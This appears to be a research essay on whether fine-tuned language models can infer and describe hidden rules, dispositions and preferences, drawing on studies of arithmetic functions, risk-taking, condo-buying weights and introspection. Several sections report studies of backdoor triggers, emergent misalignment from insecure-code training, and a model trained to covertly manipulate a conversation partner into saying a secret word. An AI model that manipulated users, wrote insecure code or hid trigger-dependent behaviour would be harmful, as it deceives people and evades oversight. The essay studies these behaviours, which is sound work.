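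## Arithmetic rules, named and unnamed

The remaining two tasks in *Connecting the Dots* involve hidden arithmetic rules. In Functions, each rule has a code name, as the cities and coins did. In Mixture of Functions, the rules have no names, so the model gets no hint that there is anything to identify.

### Nineteen functions under random names

The 19 functions each do something simple to a whole number, such as adding 14, tripling it or checking whether it is at least 3. Treutlein and colleagues gave each function a random six-letter name and fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 on 96,000 short Python programs. About half of the programs apply one function to one number between −99 and 98, and the model has to predict the output. In one program, kwoats(−75) is −19.

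Suppose a program shows f(19) = 6. The function might divide by 3 and round down, or it might subtract 13. Among integers, these rules agree only at 19, so a second pair with a different input would distinguish them. For example, f(30) is 10 under the first rule and 17 under the second.

Someone who expects a simple rule can therefore often find it from two or three pairs, whereas estimating a coin's bias takes more than a hundred flips. However, which pairs they see matters. One of the 19 functions returns the larger of its input and −2, so only inputs below −2 distinguish it from a function that returns its input unchanged.

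The other half of the training programs combine functions. Some add a number to a function's output or subtract one from it, some add or subtract the outputs of two functions, and some feed one function's output into another. Only eight functions appear in these programs:

- x + 14 and x − 11;
- 4x, and x/4 rounded down;
- the remainder when x is divided by 3;
- 3x + 2 and −5x + 3;
- the larger of x and −2.

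The researchers also tested whether a model could combine the other functions, and found this too hard for GPT-3.5 without some practice at combining. This is the only test in the paper whose type of question also appears in the training data.

### Defining, inverting and combining

In the most direct test, the model writes a function's definition as a line of Python code, and the researchers run the code on a range of inputs to check its outputs. GPT-3.5 passed for most simple functions but struggled with those that multiply and then add. It could also pick which of five code names belonged to a given function, and tell whether a function returned whole numbers, decimals or true/false values.

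Inverting a function means finding its input from its output. For example, qwyxbb subtracts 1, so if qwyxbb(n) = −76, the model should answer −75. GPT-3.5 could do this even though every training program had supplied the input and required the model to predict the output.

That is surprising because *The Reversal Curse* (2023) found that models trained on a fact in one direction often cannot produce it in the other. In one run, a small version of GPT-3 learned to give a fictional person's name from a description 99.9% of the time, but never gave the description from the name. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that arithmetic avoids this problem because a function is not an arbitrary pairing of two new things, and because the model already learned to invert functions in pretraining. If fine-tuning has linked "qwyxbb" to subtracting 1, the model can add 1 back without learning anything more.

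Combining functions went less well. On functions that had not appeared in the combination programs, the models beat the baseline by 20 percentage points when adding or subtracting two outputs, but by only 6 when applying one function to the output of another. The second task requires the model to calculate an intermediate value without writing it down. For example, if f subtracts 1 and g triples, the model has to work out that f(5) is 4 to find that g(f(5)) is 12. The researchers made the test easier by using only inputs between −15 and 14. They describe the ability as weak but statistically significant, which seems fair given that the models had practised the same kind of problem on eight other functions.

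### Imitating a rule without being able to state it

The most puzzling results are for x − 1 and x + 5, two of the easiest functions. When asked for a definition, the models gave the right one about 65% of the time for x − 1 but showed no sign of knowing it for x + 5. Neither function appeared in the combination programs, so extra practice cannot explain the difference.

For x + 5, the models often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. They had apparently learned that the function adds a small number, but not which one. The researchers do not know why this happened with x + 5 and not with x − 1. Possible causes they mention are how the model splits text into tokens and interference from the other functions in the training set. When a function's code name began with "py", the model sometimes replied with the technical label that Python prints for a function object instead of a definition. The researchers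 also warn that results for single functions are noisy and might change with another set of runs.

Unfamiliarity is not a good explanation, since few rules are more familiar than adding 5. In a separate experiment with 20 functions that add or subtract constants, most of them far less common in ordinary text, the models could define and invert even x + 883. This does not show that x + 883 is easier than x + 5, because x + 883 was one of 14 functions that also appeared in combination programs. In addition, all 20 functions added or subtracted a constant, so a model could learn the general form from any of them and then needed only the number.

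The experiment with large constants also leaves less room for memorisation. In the main experiment, each function has only 198 possible inputs, and each input appears about 13 times. A model could memorise a table of answers for each of the 19 functions and predict outputs well without having any rule to report. With large constants, the inputs run from −1,999 to 1,998. If the number of training examples was the same, each function had about 2,400 plain prediction examples for 3,998 possible inputs. More than half of the inputs would then never appear in those examples, and a memorised table would fail on the missing inputs.

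One of the researchers later looked at how a single fine-tuned model handled the function 1.75x. Its predictions were good for inputs in the training range but started to go wrong below it. Its definitions were worse, and included 2x, 1.5x, 2.8x and 3.5x. The predictions fitted the true function much better than they fitted these definitions, so the model was not using its stated formulas to predict outputs. It may have had a rough sense of the rule along with many memorised answers, or it may have had the right rule but been unable to express it. The researcher thought the errors outside the training range looked more like noise or slips in calculation than a wrong multiplier, which slightly favours the second explanation.

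As with the hidden city, the result depends on how much of the model the researchers train. Wang and colleagues reran the Functions task on Gemma 3 12B with the function 3x + 2. The model had almost no ability to describe the function when they applied LoRA to every layer, but it did well when they applied LoRA to a single early or middle layer. They suspect that training one layer works better because it avoids overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely to generalise. If so, training a model to imitate the examples as closely as possible may make it less able to state the rule they follow.

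### Rules with no name

A code name might help a model by giving it something to attach the rule to and by signaling that there is a rule to find. Treutlein and colleagues designed Mixture of Functions to see what happens without a code name.

They started with five functions: x + 5, x − 1, 3x, x/2 rounded down, and the remainder when x is divided by 2. Each fine-tuning run used two of them. Five functions make ten possible pairs, and the researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5 on each pair, for 20 models in all. (They also trained GPT-4 on this task.)

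Each training document starts with a general instruction, such as to map the input to the output, followed by three inputs whose outputs the model has to predict. One of the two functions, picked at random, produces all three outputs, and the document doesn't name it or mention that there are two. If the functions are x − 1 and 3x, one document might map 76 to 75, 45 to 44 and −19 to −20, while the next maps −26 to −78. Each model was trained on 6,000 of these documents.

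The first output in each document is unpredictable. Given 76, the best that a model can do is to put half of its probability on 75 and half on 228. After that, it can usually tell from the first answer which function is in use. To score such predictions, the researchers use

1 − ½ × (sum of |p − p*| over all possible answers)

where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer and p* is the correct probability. A perfect match scores 1. A model that always answered 75 would score only 0.5 on the first output, because it would be wrong by 0.5 on 75 and by 0.5 on 228.

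GPT-3.5 learned this task almost perfectly, so it can evidently be fine-tuned to split its predictions evenly between two answers, even though it greatly exaggerated the probabilities in the coin task.

The models were much worse at saying what they had learned. One test listed all five functions and asked which ones the user could have chosen. A model had to pick the correct two and no others, and picking two at random would succeed one time in ten. The models beat this baseline, but the paper describes their performance as poor in absolute terms. They were still better than the untrained model at saying that there were two functions, and they could give the largest or smallest output that a particular input might produce.

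A shortage of evidence does not explain the poor answers. One document is usually enough to identify the function that produced it, so an ideal reasoner needs only to see both functions at least once. The chance that n documents all use the same function is

2 × (½)ⁿ

which is already below 1% after eight documents, and the models trained on 6,000.

The comparison with Functions does not isolate the missing name as the cause of the worse results on Mixture of Functions. Mixture of Functions also has two rules where each code name had one, and a model must give both at once to get any credit. Training a model on a single unnamed function would be a cleaner test.

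Of the five tasks, this one comes closest to learning an objective. Examples of someone's choices do not usually come with a code name for what the person wants, so a model trained on them has to connect the objective to a kind of situation, just as these models had to connect two functions to a kind of prompt. The latent also describes the model's own behaviour, since asking which functions are possible is in effect asking what the model would answer, whereas City 50337 would be Paris whatever the model did.

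The resemblance has limits. A function gives each input one right output without ranking the alternatives, so these models had no preferences to learn. The prompts may also have partly served as a name. Before asking about the functions, the researchers showed the model a typical training prompt with the answers blanked out, which improved the results. They acknowledge that the models still had to associate what they had learned with a particular format. Someone who wants a model to describe an objective it has learned may not know which format to use.

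### The same examples in the prompt

When Treutlein and colleagues put training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning it, its average score across each task's tests was lower for all five tasks, though how poorly it did varied by task. The prompts held 10, 100 or 200 examples, and for most tasks the researchers selected ones relevant to the question.

| Task | Relevant examples in fine-tuning | Result with examples in the prompt |
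|---|---|---|
| Locations | about 5,000 per city | no better than baseline |
| Coins | 1,500 per coin | essentially failed |
| Functions | about 5,000 | above baseline on every test |
| Mixture of Functions | 6,000 | above baseline on most tests, but worse with more examples |
| Parity Learning | 32,000 | essentially failed, even on the training task |

There were also exceptions within tasks. GPT-3.5 was better at applying one function to the output of another when it had the examples in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. Fine-tuning had also helped least with this skill.

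Adding more examples to the prompt helped little on the Functions tests and worsened results on Mixture of Functions. Prompt length alone can hurt performance. Lampinen and colleagues found that longer prompts caused interference in Gemini 1.5 Flash, so they used only an eighth of the documents for their largest datasets.

Treutlein and colleagues take the weak results from prompts as a sign that fine-tuned models learn the latent during training, instead of working it out from recalled examples when asked. This argument is strongest for cities, coins and parity, where GPT-3.5 failed to infer the latent from examples in its prompt, and weaker for arithmetic rules, where it had some success. The main Functions experiment also repeats each input often enough to make the pairs easy to memorise. A fine-tuned model might therefore sometimes recall a few pairs and infer the rule from them. Wang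 and colleagues provide better evidence against this. They got Gemma to describe 3x + 2 by adding one learned vector wherever the function's name appeared, and a single vector seems much more likely to represent a rule than a long list of stored answers.

It was right for the argument about timing to stop GPT-3.5 from reasoning in writing about the examples in its prompt, because the fine-tuned models also had to answer without written reasoning. But this restriction makes the experiment a poor guide to which method is better at discovering a hidden rule. Anyone who can try a few candidates on paper can easily find the rule behind f(19) = 6 and f(30) = 10, and a model that can write out its reasoning may find it easily too.

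GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and stronger models made better use of the prompt. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in all preliminary tests. GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at identifying cities from examples in its prompt, but still not as good as fine-tuned models.

Other tasks give the opposite result. In *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, Yin, He and colleagues (2024) tested models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters on problems with a hidden pattern, such as sequences whose answer depends on parity or calculations with terms that cancel. The models picked up these patterns much better from examples in the prompt than from fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning used thousands of times as many examples. Fine-tuning has more to offer for code names, perhaps because a code name's meaning, unlike the answers to these problems, cannot be worked out from the question.

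The two methods can also work together. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training documents in its prompt and write down what followed from them, then added those inferences to the fine-tuning data. Models trained on the expanded data generalised better than those trained on the original documents, and in many cases better than models with the documents in their prompt. The same approach might help with x + 5, if a model first wrote out the rule it saw in a few of the pairs. But the training data would then state the rule, so the fine-tuned model wouldn't have to infer it from scattered examples.

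## Risky and safe choices: a disposition the data never names

In January 2025, Betley and colleagues made the latent a feature of the model itself, its tendency to take risks, rather than something outside it, such as a city, a coin or an arithmetic rule. They found that models could report this tendency.

Wang and colleagues, who reran the experiment, describe the training set as a variety of synthetic scenarios. Each scenario offers a risky option and a safe one but doesn't label them. In training, the correct answer is always the risky option for some models and always the safe one for others. The researchers then ask each model whether it is risky or safe.

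Training some models on risky choices and others on safe ones serves the same purpose as shuffling the code names in the city experiment. A chat model that describes itself as cautious by default would appear accurate after training on safe choices, but it would be wrong after training on risky ones.

### What one gamble reveals

How much a single training example reveals depends on the sums of money involved. The calculation below is an analysis of the design, not a result from the experiments.

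Suppose an example offers a choice between a 50% chance of $100 and a sure $60, and the correct answer is the gamble. The gamble pays $50 on average, so anyone who takes it gives up $10 on average for the chance of a bigger prize.

Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, assigns a value u(x) to each sum of money x and ranks options by their average value. If u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, then taking the gamble means that

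0.5 × u(100) + 0.5 × u(0) > u(60)

and therefore u(60) < 0.5. Someone indifferent to risk values money in proportion to its amount, which gives u(60) = 0.6. For a risk-averse person, each extra dollar is worth less than the last, which puts u(60) above 0.6. One choice therefore rules out both of these attitudes.

Taking the gamble also sets a minimum for how much the person likes risk. If value grows as a power of the amount, so that u(x) = (x/100)ᵃ, then a = 1 means indifference to risk and a > 1 means a taste for it. The person takes the gamble only if 0.6ᵃ < 0.5, which requires a to be above about 1.36.

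The choice does not quite prove a general taste for risk. Someone who needs exactly $100 for a ticket home might gamble this once and be cautious about everything else. A few more examples with different amounts would make that explanation unlikely.

The result also depends on the size of the sure payment. If it is $40, the gamble pays more on average, so someone indifferent to risk would take it, and so would someone slightly averse to risk (any a above about 0.76). A model trained only on examples like this could be maximising its average winnings rather than seeking risk. Only examples in which the risky option pays less on average can distinguish the two.

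When the examples are of that kind, the evidence is redundant. If the only question is whether the model should be risky or safe, one choice nearly settles it, whereas one distance to City 50337 or one coin flip settles very little. Further gambles are useful mainly for ruling out other rules, such as always taking the largest prize. To separate that rule from a taste for risk, one could offer an even chance of $100 or nothing against a 99% chance of $49 and a 1% chance of $150. Both pay about $50 on average, but the second has the larger top prize and much less risk.

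A correct self-description is therefore poor evidence that the model combined scattered clues. It is more surprising that fine-tuning changed the model's answers to questions about itself, because the training raised the probability of certain options and never rewarded the model for describing itself.

### How often the models described themselves correctly

Wang and colleagues used Gemma 3 12B and counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right token the highest probability. The model identified its disposition about as well when they trained all its layers as when they trained a single layer between the 20th and 30th. But in the city and function tasks, training all the layers had left the same model almost unable to state the latent. That difference might reflect the simpler evidence in the risk task, but the tasks also differ in other ways. For example, choosing between "risky"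 and "safe" is much easier than naming a city.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues reran three of Betley and colleagues' experiments, each on a different open model. One was the risk task. In another, the model learned to write insecure software, such as C programs with memory leaks. The third was a game in which the model had to get the user to say a secret word, either "ring" or "spring".

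For each task, the paper compares two LoRA set-ups. The smaller uses rank 1, the lowest possible, on one weight matrix in a single layer. The larger uses a higher rank on every layer, given as 32 in one place and 64 in another. The table shows the share of answers that the paper classifies as correct self-descriptions.

| Task | Model | Rank 1, one layer | Higher rank, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
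| Risky choices | Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Word game, "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Word game, "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.68 |

The single-layer figures are slightly inflated because they come from whichever layer worked best for each task. Even so, a very small change to a model can evidently alter both its choices and how it describes itself.

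The questions were short and direct. One was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" Another told the model that it had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way and asked which way. The questions about code included "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and a request for a security rating from 0 to 100.

A perfect score on such questions means little unless we know how the model answered before fine-tuning. The table doesn't include that baseline, but another experiment in the paper offers a rough substitute. When Bozoukov and colleagues steered Qwen with vectors trained on the wrong task, it described itself as risk-seeking in 10% to 11% of answers and as a writer of insecure code in 18% to 22%. The fine-tuned models scored far higher, so it is unlikely that they were already inclined to give these answers. The perfect risk score came from Gemma, however, so the substitute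 baseline for it comes from a different model.

A different control would test whether the answers are about the model itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, for example how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The predictions barely correlated with what the models did (+0.04). The same models' answers about capable AI agents in general predicted their behaviour somewhat better (+0.16). Most of what the models said about themselves was a general theory of AI assistants, biased towards flattering answers.

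That result doesn't contradict the risk experiments. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict how their behaviour varied across situations, whereas a model fine-tuned to always gamble has a uniform disposition that one word can describe. But the result is a reason not to assume that models can describe their ordinary tendencies as well as those researchers trained into them.

Their control would also be easy to apply here. One could ask a model fine-tuned on gambles whether AI assistants in general prefer risk or safety. If its answer for them was also "risk", fine-tuning might have made the word more likely without teaching the model anything about itself in particular.

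An accurate self-description does not have to come from introspection. Lindsey (2025) requires in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that, among other things, the description causally depend on the internal state it describes. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that accuracy alone cannot establish introspection.

### From insecure code to a harmful self-image

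The evidence in the insecure-code task is also largely redundant, though a single example is less decisive than a costly gamble because competent programmers make mistakes. Suppose an ordinary programmer leaves a security flaw in one program out of five and a careless one does so every time. One flawed program multiplies the odds that the programmer is careless rather than ordinary by five, and four in a row multiply them by 625. Each additional flawed program makes it less likely that the first was a slip, but they are all evidence of the same thing.

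Later work suggests the change in self-description can extend well beyond code. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions or 800 trivia questions with wrong answers. Such training can make a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The models then rated themselves on six scales, such as harmless to harmful and honest to dishonest, with no examples of their behaviour in the prompt.

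The original models rated themselves at about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. The average was 0.36 after training on insecure code and 0.62 after training on wrong trivia answers. Training the same models further on secure code or correct answers lowered the ratings to 0.23 and 0.14, respectively. Across 15 models, self-ratings correlated at 0.79 with the harmfulness of the models' actual answers.

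These ratings are less directly related to the training data than the answer "insecure" is, because a memory leak in a program is not evidence of whether its author is honest. They are also contrary to the flattering bias that Blandfort and Pawar found.

The models' ratings did not always match their behaviour, however. The retrained trivia models rated themselves at only 0.14, but their answers still scored 0.43 for harmfulness. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, which used only the most harmful of ten answers to provocative prompts. A model that has become more inclined to talk like a villain may also call itself evil for the same reason that it insults people, and a high correlation between ratings and behaviour would not distinguish this from self-knowledge.

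### A disposition that depends on a trigger

In one version of the risk task, the model can learn to choose correctly and still fail to describe what it learned. In the training examples, the risky choice is correct when the prompt contains a particular trigger, and the safe choice is correct otherwise. Researchers call this kind of hidden condition a backdoor, and they test whether the model reports having one.

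Wang and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B learned the choices with an accuracy of about 1.0 on scenarios it had not seen in training, whether they used LoRA or trained a steering vector. When asked about the backdoor, the fine-tuned model did worse than the original model.

The trigger changes the kind of evidence as well as the disposition. Examples suggest a risk-seeking model when they contain the trigger and a cautious one when they don't. A learner could discover that the trigger makes the difference only by comparing the two kinds of example, so the evidence is partly complementary. One possible conclusion is that self-description fails when the model has to combine different examples.

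The comparison is too confounded to support that conclusion. A chat model may find it harder to output "I have a backdoor" than "I like risk", however well it has learned the pattern in its training data. Betley and colleagues also got better results on this test than the rerun did, so the failure may be due more to the model or the training procedure than to the evidence.

### A taste for risk, or a way of answering lotteries

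The risk experiments are fair evidence that the model adopted a preference for risk, and the model also describes that preference accurately. But they don't show that it pursues risk as an objective, because every test offered it a risky option. An agent with that objective would also seek risk when nobody offered a gamble, perhaps by staking money it had already won.

Some evidence suggests that a tendency to make risky choices can be narrow. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, studied four open models without fine-tuning them on risk. The models played two psychology games, one about turning over cards and the other about pumping up a balloon, in which continuing for more reward also risks a loss. They also answered one questionnaire about their willingness to take risks and another about their personality.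 The researchers then used steering vectors to push the models towards more or less risk and measured both their play and their answers.

Vectors made from descriptions of adventurous people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons but changed the play in none. Vectors made from a model's own choices in a game changed the play in all 16 comparisons and had only weak, inconsistent effects on the answers. They kept only 7% of their effect when used in the other game.

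This shows that describing oneself as a risk-taker and taking risks need not change together, which makes the fine-tuning result more interesting. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on risky choices may strengthen the link between the two, which is weak in the original model. But their choice-based vectors barely carried over from cards to balloons, so a model that reliably chooses risky lotteries after fine-tuning might play a card game no more boldly than before.

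Some of the vectors came from instructions to take or avoid risk in a particular game. Their effect on play fell to about a third when the researchers removed features unrelated to risk as such, mainly a tendency to choose larger quantities. Apparent boldness in a game about how many cards to turn over may therefore be partly a preference for big numbers. A model trained on lotteries with big prizes could learn the same shortcut and take the largest prize.

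### Why the word game is closer to a goal

The secret-word task comes from OpenAI's *MakeMeSay* evaluation. According to its documentation, two AI systems hold a conversation of up to 30 turns, and one of them, the manipulator, has to get the other to say a codeword without arousing suspicion. The manipulator breaks the rules if it says the word first, and it loses if the other player can work out what the word was. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o won about 30% of the time without fine-tuning for the task.

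Bozoukov and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B to play the manipulator in a word game, where success depends on what another party says. A simple habit of picking one kind of option is enough in a lottery, but in the word game the most obvious habit that training could instil, saying "ring" a lot, would lose every time. The model has to influence the other party indirectly and adapt to the replies it gets.

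The evidence is also less redundant. For example, the manipulator might ask about a marriage proposal in one conversation, a boxing match in another and a telephone in a third. The first could be an attempt to get the user to say "ring", "knee" or "yes", the second "ring", "gloves" or "punch", and the third "ring", "call" or "hello". Only "ring" fits all three, much as only one area of the globe fits several distances. The real training conversations may not resemble this example. If most of them are about jewellery, any one of them would be enough to identify the word.

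The word game therefore comes close to a case that the city and risk experiments don't test, in which the latent is the model's own objective and no single example reveals it. The models named or used the right word in 56% to 72% of answers, a lower rate than for risk or code. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the single-layer models did slightly worse than the fully trained ones because the word game is more complex. That complexity might also explain the lower rates overall, but the three tasks used different models and different questions, and choosing between "risk" and "safety" is easier than thinking of "spring" unprompted.

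Some questions also required the model to give a dictionary definition of the word, describe a situation in which it would naturally come up, or name a film with the word in its title. Like the question about food in City 50337, these required the model to combine the latent with knowledge from pretraining. A multiple-choice version listed ten words, so guessing would succeed one time in ten.

Most of these questions, however, ask which word the model is trying to get the user to say, which is a substantial hint that such a word exists. They test whether the model can describe or use its target, but not whether it will pursue that target in a new way. The published rates cover only these answers, so they don't show how often the fine-tuned models won the game.

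A stricter test would use a task unlike the conversations the model trained on. A model trained on "ring" could, for example, write a quiz for the user. If the answers to its questions were repeatedly "ring", the model would be pursuing the same result in a new way. If the quiz looked like any other, fine-tuning might have taught the model only how to steer a chat.

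## Random attribute weights: recovering a detailed objective from choices

The condo study by Plunkett and colleagues is the preference experiment most similar to the hidden-city design. As with City 50337, the latent belongs to a named entity, the evidence is numerical, and a single example reveals little. But in the condo study, the model has to infer a set of preferences far more detailed than "risky".

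The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 characters. Each character shops for one kind of thing, such as condos for Macbeth, refrigerators for Thor and central vacuum systems for Jason Bourne. Each character's options always have the same five attributes, which for Bourne are suction power, noise, dirt capacity, hose reach and filtration. Each attribute has a random weight between −100 and +100, so Bourne is as likely to want a noisy vacuum as a quiet one.

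A system prompt gives the model the job of making hypothetical decisions for different people or characters. The model is then given two options and must answer with only "A" or "B". The training data contains 50 choices per character, or 5,000 in all, but never the attribute weights. The model went through the data three times.

### How choices narrow the weights

Two attributes are enough to show how this works. Suppose a character's weights are 60 and −30. Option A exceeds option B by 0.4 on the first attribute and by 0.7 on the second, on a scale where an attribute's full range is 1. A's advantage is

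60 × 0.4 + (−30) × 0.7 = 24 − 21 = 3

so the character picks A. Someone who sees only the options and the choice learns that

0.4w₁ + 0.7w₂ > 0

On a graph with w₁ on one axis and w₂ on the other, this rules out every pair of weights on one side of a line through the origin. The remaining half-plane contains the true weights, but also (50, 50) and (−20, 90). The observer can't yet tell whether the character likes or dislikes either attribute.

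Now suppose that A exceeds B by 0.3 and 0.8. Its advantage is 18 − 24 = −6, so the character picks B, and the observer learns that 0.3w₁ + 0.8w₂ < 0. Neither choice alone determines the sign of either weight, but both conditions can hold only if w₁ is positive, w₂ is negative, and the size of w₂ is between 0.375 and 0.571 times that of w₁. The possible directions of (w₁, w₂) now span a wedge of about 9 degrees out of 360.

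These two choices were informative because they were close. If A were ahead by 0.9 on the first attribute and behind by 0.5 on the second, it would win by 69, but the observer would learn nothing new, because any weights in the wedge would lead to the same choice.

More choices between closely matched options would pin down the ratios between the weights more precisely, but they would never reveal the weights' overall size. Weights of 20 and −10 would fit the choices just as well as 60 and −30. Not knowing the overall size barely affects the scores in the experiment. With five weights drawn uniformly between −100 and 100, someone who knew every ratio but had to guess the overall size would still achieve a correlation of about 0.99 with the true weights. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) reran the experiment on open models and avoided the problem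 by rescaling each character's weights so that the largest was always 100 or −100.

With five attributes, each choice cuts a five-dimensional space in half. Fifty cuts can divide that space into at most 463,052 regions, and the character's choices identify one of them. The choices therefore provide at most 19 bits of information, or less than 0.4 bits each on average, because later choices partly repeat what earlier ones implied. By comparison, a coin flip provides about a hundredth of a bit, and a first distance to the hidden city provides between four and five bits.

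A learner could also estimate the weights without working out any half-planes, by subtracting the rejected option's attributes from the chosen option's for each choice and adding up the results. The three choices above give (0.4, 0.7), (−0.3, −0.8) and (0.9, −0.5). These add up to (1.0, −0.6), which is already close to the true ratio of 1 to −0.5. If attribute values are spread evenly over their ranges, the sum from 50 choices with five attributes should correlate with the true weights at roughly 0.9.

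Fine-tuning suits this kind of tally for the same reason it suits counting coin flips. As with the hidden city, the pieces of evidence complement each other, but combining them may require only counting.

### What the models learned and reported

To find out which weights the fine-tuned models were using, Plunkett and colleagues had the models make 50 new choices for each character. They then used logistic regression, a statistical method, to find the weights that best predicted those choices. These are the models' *learned* weights, as opposed to the *target* weights used to generate the training data.

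The researchers also showed each model ten more pairs of options per character and told it to rate how heavily it had weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, instead of reporting its decision. They averaged the ten answers. They asked each question in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't look back at its choices and infer the weights from them.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
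|---|---|---|
| Learned weights with target weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights with learned weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Original model's reports with the fine-tuned model's learned weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported with learned, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reported with actual, for preferences never trained, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

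The first row shows that the models' choices followed the hidden preferences well. The true match may be somewhat better, since 50 choices give only an imprecise estimate of five weights.

The models' reports were much less precise than their choices. If the weights followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that the model got the direction of a preference right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The weights don't follow a bell curve, so the 68% figure is only a rough guide.

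Before any fine-tuning, the original models' reports hardly correlated with the learned weights. This is evidence that the fine-tuned models weren't just describing what most people want. Such descriptions could have been fairly accurate if a model had learned only part of Macbeth's random preferences and otherwise kept its common-sense view that people like high ceilings. But the original models have the same common sense, so their reports would then have correlated with the learned weights too.

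A list of weights is also harder for the model to report than a city. The model already had a concept of Paris, but it probably had no concept of a buyer who wants high ceilings, mildly dislikes natural light and strongly prefers a noisy street. It may have linked Macbeth to several simpler ideas, such as "wants high ceilings", but it would still have had to represent roughly how strong each preference was.

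### Practice at reporting

In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to give accurate reports. They fine-tuned the models on one correct report for each of 50 characters, tested them on the other 50, then repeated this with the halves swapped. The correlation between reported and learned weights rose to about 0.75. The best result the paper cites for people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

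The researchers deliberately used the target weights as the correct answers in this training, even though the models' learned weights differed slightly. The differences probably reflected common-sense preferences that the models had kept, and the researchers didn't want the models to improve merely by learning to report those preferences.

A third experiment used 100 new characters with new kinds of purchases, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models had no training on these characters' choices, so they had to rely on existing assumptions about what the characters would want. Training on reports about the original characters still raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

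The models may have improved because they learned how to use negative numbers, rather than because they gained better access to what drives their choices. The question is how "heavily" the model weighted each attribute, so a model might answer 80 for noise because noise matters a great deal, even though its choices favor quiet and imply a weight of −80. Fifty worked examples would make the meaning of a negative number clear, which would also help with new characters. Comparing the absolute values of the weights would show how much of the improvement comes from getting the signs right.

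The random weights had ruled out common sense as an explanation for accurate self-reports, but it is possible again in the third experiment. If a model chooses a cereal for Valjean based on common sense about poor, hungry men, it can use the same common sense to guess the weights. Atkinson and colleagues suggest this explanation for a similar result, in which most of the open models they tested could describe their preferences better than chance before any fine-tuning. A useful control would be to have a second model guess the first model's weights. If its guesses were as accurate as the first model's reports, those reports would not require any special self-knowledge.

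### Macbeth's preferences or the model's own

The model's choices follow the hidden weights on new items, which meets one part of the definition of adoption. But the model may have learned only what Macbeth likes, and the prompts support this interpretation because they describe the whole task as deciding on behalf of others.

The experiment cannot show whether the model adopted the weights as its own or learned a fact about Macbeth, partly because each character shops for only one kind of thing. Only Macbeth chooses condos, so the model could have attached the weights to Macbeth, to condos or to the combination. If it attached them to condos, it might also apply them when Hamlet is buying, or when a user asks which of two condos the model itself would pick. Consistently using the weights for its own choice would be good evidence that it had adopted them, while returning to ordinary tastes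 as soon as Macbeth's name disappeared would suggest that it had learned a fact about him.

In a follow-up, the researchers could delete every name from the training data without creating contradictions, because no two characters shop for the same thing. The data would then describe a single decision-maker with 100 sets of preferences, one for each kind of purchase, and the prompt could make clear that the decision-maker is the model. This would test whether the model can recover an objective of its own that no single choice reveals.

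### Looking inward or a side effect of training

How the models produce accurate reports is also disputed. One explanation is that the model introspects, meaning that its report depends on whatever drives its choices. Another is that training on choices has the side effect of teaching the model to give matching answers about weights. Plunkett and colleagues say their experiments don't decide between the two.

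Morris and Plunkett (2025) call the second possibility "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. An intervention changes a model's internal state and also produces an accurate report of that state, but the report doesn't depend on the state. For example, fine-tuning might make a model risk-seeking and separately store the belief "I am risk-seeking". If the model then stopped being risk-seeking, it would still report that it was. Both researchers worked on the condo experiments, which they include among the experiments open to this objection.

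The distinction matters in practice because a stored belief can be accurate in situations that resemble the training data and wrong elsewhere, while a report that depends on the model's actual preferences should change when those preferences change.

Training models to report accurately may not solve the problem. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes models trained on correct reports of their own internal signals, such as a neuron's activation. Their reports tracked the signals well under normal conditions but poorly when the researchers altered the signals directly. The improvement to 0.75 in the condo study could have the same weakness.

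Lindsey is more inclined to see introspection in such results. He points to the risk experiment, in which a model could describe its taste for risk even when it had learned only a steering vector, and concludes that such self-awareness comes "at least in part" from an introspective mechanism. But causal bypassing could also explain this. The vector might make the model more likely both to choose the gamble and to say "risky", without the second effect depending on the first.

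The condo study is also hard to classify in Lindsey's terms. He prefers to use "introspection" only for a model's access to its current internal states, and "self-modeling" for its reports of facts about itself, such as how it would respond in some scenario. The question in the condo prompt, how heavily the model weighted each attribute "while making your decision", seems to be about its current state. But a model could answer it by recalling what it would generally choose for Macbeth.

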